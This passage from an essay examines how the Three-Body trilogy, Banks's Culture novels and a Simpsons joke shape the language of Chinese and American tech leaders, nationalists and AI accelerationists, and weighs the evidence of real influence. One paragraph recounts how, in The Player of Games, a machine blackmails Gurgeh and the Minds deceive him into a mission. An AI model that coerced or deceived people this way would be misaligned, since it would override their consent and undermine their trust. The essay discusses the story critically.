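Their industry also took phrases from it. In *Death's End* an alien weapon destroys the solar system by flattening it into two dimensions. Chinese businesspeople call it a "dimensional strike" when a competitor attacks from a position where its victim can't fight back. Wei's example is an app that people use many times a day wiping out one they use occasionally. The "dark forest" is Luo Ji's picture of a universe in which every civilization hides and shoots first, partly because a weak neighbour may suddenly leap ahead. Wei thought the idea of a sudden leap frightened founders who, within a few years, had watched Google overtake Yahoo and Baidu fall behind Alibaba and Tencent.

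These expressions have lasted. Afra Wang, in *The China Tech Canon*, calls them common shorthand in boardrooms and policy circles, and mentions countless essays on "Three-Body management science". Her list includes "wallfacer" and "wallbreaker". The Wallbreakers of *The Dark Forest* belong to the ETO, so businesspeople have borrowed at least one word from the defectors. They seem to use it without the sense of treason, to mean somebody who sees through a competitor's strategy.

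In these phrases, a company stands for a civilization and the other companies are its enemies. Nobody has to choose between humanity and something stronger, as a defector does.

Some technologists have applied the trilogy to AI. *The Paradox of Wall-Facers and Transparent Minds in the LLM Era* (Ou, 2026), a blog post by a researcher on how people use AI, connects the Wallfacers' hidden plans and the Trisolarans' visible thoughts to language models. Zhou has remained interested since his film role, and in March 2026 he joined Liu and two others on a panel about whether AI will make humans obsolete. Mi, Liu and colleagues (2026) published the discussion as a dialogue, *现实的引力与想象的边界*.

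Liu used to find the business readings funny. In DW's *专访刘慈欣："我不想告诉你什么，只想讲这个故事"* (2018), he described a speaker at a blockchain conference who said the trilogy reflected blockchain thinking. Liu protested that he had finished it before blockchains existed. His dates are slightly off, since Bitcoin started in 2009 and the last volume came out later, but it is easy to believe that he had never thought of blockchains. The same year, in *刘慈欣：没有一个科幻作家预言到了移动互联网时代*, he told the state radio station Voice of China that it was quite normal for the internet industry to find the dark forest and the dimensional strike in his book, because readers find all sorts of things in any story that is good enough.

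### Why readers hate Cheng Xin more than the ETO

Zhang (2024), in *The ‘Three-Body Problem’, the Imperative of Survival*, found that the character Chinese techno-nationalists hate is Cheng Xin, who gives up the broadcast switch in *Death's End* rather than doom both worlds. The characters who sell out the Earth to a foreign power would have been an obvious insult for nationalists to use against their opponents.

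Zhang's essay looks at online posts by people known in China as the "industrial party", who believe that technologically advanced countries will always threaten backward ones and who despise anything they consider sentimental. Their heroes in the trilogy are hard men. One is Thomas Wade, an intelligence chief who says that we would lose much if we lost our human nature, but everything if we lost our bestial nature. Another is Zhang Beihai, a naval officer who hides his certainty that humanity will lose, hijacks a warship on the eve of the decisive battle and flees into space. Under military law he is a deserter and a thief, but his fans forgive him because he does it so that some humans will survive.

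They call Cheng Xin a "holy mother", slang for someone who is too compassionate, and a member of the "white left", an insult for Western-style liberals. One columnist on the news site Sohu presents her as a satire on feminists and gay rights campaigners. Another, with about 100,000 followers on the question-and-answer site Zhihu, claims that long peace has made Norway as soft as the society that chose Cheng Xin. He compares Anders Breivik, who murdered 77 people there in 2011, to Wade.

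Some readers also apply the stories to politics between states. In a popular Zhihu thread on why humanity picked Cheng Xin to hold the switch, the most upvoted answers treat Earth as China and Trisolaris as the United States. One of them, with more than 80,000 votes, is from the official account of the Communist Youth League. Several answers blame Trisolaran cultural influence for making humans trusting, and one writer mocks people who came to see the aliens as the "conscience of the universe", a dig at Chinese liberals who admire America. These posters do imagine an enemy within, but its members are not defectors, because they have been duped by the other side's films and don't know what they are helping.

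Zhang doesn't ask why the ETO plays so small a part. A plausible reason is that it isn't much use for attacking liberals. Its members want the aliens to win, and hardly anyone would believe that of a neighbour who supports refugees. Cheng Xin means well, so someone can use her to argue that good intentions get people killed.

The essay shows that this rhetoric exists and that some of it is very popular. It can't show how many of the trilogy's readers agree, since Zhang chose the posts for what they illustrate and people also upvote answers for being witty. It also doesn't show that the trilogy converted anyone. Zhang concludes that it gave right-wing nationalists a language to express "pre-existing beliefs", and that these beliefs are not especially Chinese. The dark forest closely resembles neorealism, an American theory of international relations in which states can never be sure of one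 another's intentions and must put survival first.

Liu encouraged some of this by saying that Cheng Xin cares only about the peace of her own conscience, and that sacrificing one's conscience is much harder than sacrificing one's life. Zhang expects that the far-right uses of Liu's books would disturb Liu, but doesn't think they come entirely from misreading.

By October 2026 he had become less relaxed about his readers. He said he had lit a fire he could no longer control. According to Chen, he meant that people had taken the trilogy's darkest ideas as a description of how civilizations really behave. He was talking about the dark forest and didn't mention the ETO. The remark expresses a novelist's feeling about his audience, so we can't infer from it whether anyone has acted on those ideas.

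### Kind machines in charge

In the fiction that American technology leaders praise most often, machines rule people and everybody is better off for it. In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, which began in 1987, artificial intelligences called Minds run the spaceships and the huge artificial worlds where most citizens live. There is no money, nobody needs to work, and people can change sex or live for centuries. The Minds are roughly what Greer hopes Samaritan will be in *Person of Interest*. A human who helps them isn't a defector by this report's definition, because he has no reason to expect them to harm humanity.

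Boucher and McAvan (2026), in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy’s Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, collect the endorsements. They vary in quality:

| Who | What connects him with the Culture novels | How good the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | Called himself a "utopian anarchist of the kind best described by Iain Banks" and named his family office after the novel *Excession* | His own words and choices |
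| Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | Called the series "formative" and "the best picture of a post-AGI future" | His own words, repeated over several years |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | Discussed *The Player of Games* in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* | His own words, in a considered text |
| Jeff Bezos | Called Banks "a huge personal favourite" | His own words, while Amazon was planning a Culture series |
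| Mark Zuckerberg | Chose *The Player of Games* for his public reading list in 2015 | Shows that he picked it, and little more |
| Sam Altman | Commentators compare OpenAI's vision with the Culture | Other people's comparison |

The evidence that Altman prefers Banks is weaker than Boucher and McAvan's abstract suggests by listing him among those who have declared that preference. ChinaTalk's *Ken Liu on AI and Freedom* names Altman's favourite show as *Pantheon*, an animated series about uploaded human minds. The series is based on stories by Ken Liu, who also translated two volumes of the trilogy.

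Zuckerberg's list, A Year of Books, also included *The Three-Body Problem*. He told his followers that it would make a fun break from all the economics and social science. That is an ordinary reason to read a novel, so its place on the list is weak evidence of his agenda.

Amodei uses *The Player of Games* to illustrate an argument he has already made on other grounds, that fairness and cooperation can win even in a contest that suits their opponents. In the novel, Gurgeh, a citizen of the Culture, travels to a cruel empire where a very complex game decides who rules. He plays in the Culture's spirit and beats players brought up to dominate.

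He leaves out how Gurgeh comes to be there. A small, spiteful machine helps him cheat in a game at home and then blackmails him, which pushes him into accepting the mission. The Minds' representatives don't tell him that they expect his success to bring the empire down. In espionage terms he is a coerced agent, and for most of the book also a deceived one. Banks lets the reader think the result was worth it while noticing that machines arranged it without asking Gurgeh.

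*Consider Phlebas*, a favourite of Hassabis's, instead follows a character who opposes the machines. Horza is a shape-changing humanoid who spies for the Idirans, a race of religious conquerors at war with the Culture. He doesn't share their faith and knows how many people they kill, but he helps them because they are living creatures and he thinks machines rule the Culture. He is the opposite of the Cosmist who would risk humanity to build a god, and Banks presents his reasons fairly before showing how badly he has chosen. An AI developer who had absorbed the book would at least know the case against his own machines.

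### Copying the stories or misreading them

Charles Stross, a British science fiction novelist, argued in 2023 that Silicon Valley's billionaires grew up on classic American science fiction and are now trying to make it come true. He illustrated this with a joke in which a writer invents a horrible device called the Torment Nexus as a warning, and a technology company proudly announces that it has built one. Stross, whom Boucher and McAvan quote at length, argues that the billionaires have mistaken cautionary tales for plans to follow.

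He argues that they have misread the books they love, which is also an objection to his argument. If he is right about that, the books didn't give them their aims, because a reader who takes a warning as a business plan must already have had that plan, or something close to it.

The description also fits some of the books much better than others. Cyberpunk, the branch of science fiction that includes *Neuromancer*, does contain warnings, but Banks meant the Culture to be an attractive place, and Hassabis and Amodei take it as one. Any misreading would be of its politics. The critic Constance Grady points out that Banks was a socialist who hated the very rich, and called the Culture "socialist from the outside, anarchist from the inside". Musk describes himself as that sort of anarchist while owning several of the world's largest companies. Still, a reader can want the Culture's machines without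 wanting its economics, just as many people who oppose monarchy enjoy Tolkien's stories about kings.

Boucher and McAvan think the novels themselves allow the billionaires' reading. The Culture has a secret service, Special Circumstances, which does wicked things for good ends, and its citizens leave the important decisions to superintelligent machines. A reader who already believes that clever people should be free to break rules for everybody's benefit will find that belief in the novels without distorting them much. Boucher and McAvan are hostile critics, and their reading is partly an indictment, but Gurgeh's story supports it.

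Critics also disagree about how the stories are supposed to have influenced technology leaders. Stross thinks these leaders are copying fictional dystopias. The journalist Sam Freedman suggests that they see cyberpunk as an accurate prediction of a world they must escape. If both building a dystopia and fleeing one count as proof of influence, almost any behaviour would.

According to 72news.ru's *Фантасты объяснили разницу в страхах перед ИИ в Китае и на Западе* (2026), a Russian summary of a *New Scientist* article, the American novelist Annalee Newitz thinks that fictional machine saviours and punishers, modelled on the Christian God, affect how politicians regulate AI. In the same piece, the Chinese novelist Chen Qiufan says that people in China more often picture AI as a helper or a bureaucrat, and that their deepest fear is being late to another industrial revolution. Chen's generalisation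 about a billion people probably has many exceptions, but it matches Zhang's nationalists, who worry about technological weakness and say little about machines taking over.

### The newsreader and the ants

The most widely quoted defector in English is a comic one, the newsreader Kent Brockman in a 1994 episode of *The Simpsons*. Some ants escape aboard a space shuttle, and one drifts so close to the camera that it looks enormous. Brockman concludes that giant ants have captured the crew and will soon enslave the Earth. He announces, "I, for one, welcome our new insect overlords," and offers to help with "rounding up others to toil in their underground sugar caves".

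People often trace the Brockman joke to *Empire of the Ants*, a 1977 film loosely based on a story by H. G. Wells, in which giant ants have a Florida town working for them at a sugar refinery. The queen controls the townspeople with her scent, so they are more like Heinlein's hosts than like traitors. Brockman believes the ants will enslave humanity and volunteers to help them of his own accord, mentioning his qualifications. He is the kind of collaborator that Wells's artilleryman predicted. When it turns out that there are no giant ants, he hastily reaffirms his loyalty to his country.

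Ken Jennings, a former software engineer and the most successful contestant in the history of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, applied the line to computers in February 2011. When he was about to lose an exhibition match to IBM's computer Watson, he wrote under his last answer that he, for one, welcomed our new computer overlords. He later wrote in *Slate* that he and the other human contestant were the first knowledge workers to lose their jobs to a thinking machine.

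Jennings was being a good loser. He wasn't helping Watson, which he had just spent two games trying to beat. Nearly everyone who repeats the phrase when a new robot appears is also joking, without helping the machine. The phrase is funny because a gadget is so unlike an overlord, so its popularity doesn't show that people want machines to rule them. If anything, it suggests that they find the idea absurd. The joke does keep Brockman's type familiar, so that even English speakers who have never heard of the ETO can recognise a person who joins the winning side too early.

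### Has anyone been called an Adventist?

Comparing AI accelerationists to the ETO doesn't seem to have caught on, even though the comparison is easy to make and the trilogy has sold over 6 million copies in 23 languages. *Liu Cixin dissects the popularity of his epic work* (Yang, 2025) takes that sales figure from a Chinese state book exporter. Published writing in English and Chinese offers no clear case of a critic using "ETO", "Adventist" or *jianglinpai*, the Chinese name for Evans's faction, as a label for people who want to speed up AI. Scattered posts in forums and chat groups, which are hard to search, may well do so.

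Critics make the accusation of betrayal in other terms. Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) states that the aim of effective accelerationism, taken seriously, is to hasten the "replacement and extinction of humanity by machines". Liu's Adventists have almost the same programme, with aliens in place of machines. This is an opponent's description, and it wouldn't fit accelerationists such as Andreessen, who expects people to stay in charge.

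Insults in this argument tend to come from religion rather than from these stories. Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race* (2026) reports that on the day of a violent attack, Andreessen blamed "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult", meaning people who warn that AI could kill everyone, and posted a photograph of the murderer Charles Manson. Readers understand "cult" as an insult even if they have never read a novel. "Adventist" would be a confusing insult in English because it already means a member of a Christian church.

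Accelerationists don't choose the label for themselves. One of them recalled wanting "an ideology where the engineers and builders are heroes", according to DT Next's *The Automation Race*. The ETO's scientists, by contrast, sabotage other people's research.

### Whether the stories changed anyone

Hassabis's word "formative" is among the better evidence that these stories influenced people in technology. He was born in 1976 and could have read Banks as a teenager, long before he helped found DeepMind in 2010. He has also repeated the claim for years. But he is describing his youth after great success, when it is tempting to see a direct path from early influences to later work. He was also a chess prodigy, and many children who excel at games become interested in thinking machines without being influenced by fiction.

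The dates fit the idea less well for the Chinese founders. Liu Chuanzhi started the company that became Lenovo in 1984, Ma co-founded Tencent in 1998, Li co-founded Baidu in 2000, and Zhou's 360 dates from 2005. *The Three-Body Problem* began to appear in 2006, so it can't have made these men competitive, although it might have affected what they did later. Wang traces Lei Jun's career directly to a book, but that book is nonfiction. She recounts that in 1987, as a computer science student at Wuhan University, he read *Fire in the Valley*, a history of the early personal computer industry, and lay awake for nights dreaming of building a world-class company. She may be right about its influence, but other students in Wuhan must have read the same book and taken ordinary jobs.

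Wei unintentionally gives a good argument that people choose books that suit them. Before the trilogy, he writes, Chinese internet companies were devoted to martial-arts novels, which also teach that the strongest make the rules. At Alibaba, according to Wang, employees took nicknames from the novelist Jin Yong's characters, and a meeting room was named after a mountain stronghold in his novels. If the same people drew the same lesson from the martial-arts novels and then from the trilogy, they had probably already learned it from their own industry.

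Choice and influence can both be at work. Someone may read a book because it won a prize or because his boss keeps quoting it, and then be persuaded by it. Separating the two takes an experiment, and the best-known one on this subject had mixed results. In 2018 the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter published a survey of Americans' attitudes to weapons that select their own targets. People who had watched more films about armed machines opposed such weapons more strongly. The researchers also reminded some respondents of science fiction before asking their opinions, which strengthened opposition mainly among those who watched a lot of it.

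The researchers controlled only the reminder, so the link between watching and opposing could run either way. People who already fear robots may enjoy frightening films about them. The reminder shows that a story can affect an answer once somebody brings it to mind, though the effect may be brief. Young and Carpenter also surveyed members of the public, so their results don't show whether a novel affects an engineer's decisions over ten years. Testing that would require persuading a large number of young engineers to read randomly assigned books.

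Occasionally a story's influence on a decision can be traced. In June 1983 Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames*, a film in which a teenager breaks into the computer that controls America's nuclear missiles and nearly starts a war. The journalist Fred Kaplan has described how the president then asked his most senior general whether such a thing could happen. The general later told him that the problem was much worse than he thought, and the inquiry led to a presidential directive on computer security in 1984. The endorsements of Banks and Liu include no comparable evidence of influence. Reagan could turn a film into a directive so quickly because he was president, but the head of an AI company has similar freedom inside his own firm, so such evidence could exist there too.

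Several of the people who have looked most closely at the influence of these stories think it is limited. Boucher and McAvan deny that fiction strictly determines what technology leaders do, and treat Banks's work as a ready-made picture that leaders can point to when they need to justify themselves. Wang says such books "don't dictate policy or product" but shape people's sense of what a hero or a failure looks like. Ken Liu told ChinaTalk that science fiction is closer to mythology than to prophecy, and that the stories that last are those whose metaphors people can think with.

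Even when a manager already distrusts a rival company, the metaphor he chooses can affect his reasoning. If he says that the two companies are in a dark forest, he is also saying that talking is pointless, because in Liu's universe nobody can ever establish that a stranger is friendly. Real companies can sign contracts, hire each other's staff and go to court. An argument about whether to trust the rival should mention these things, but the metaphor makes them easy to leave out.
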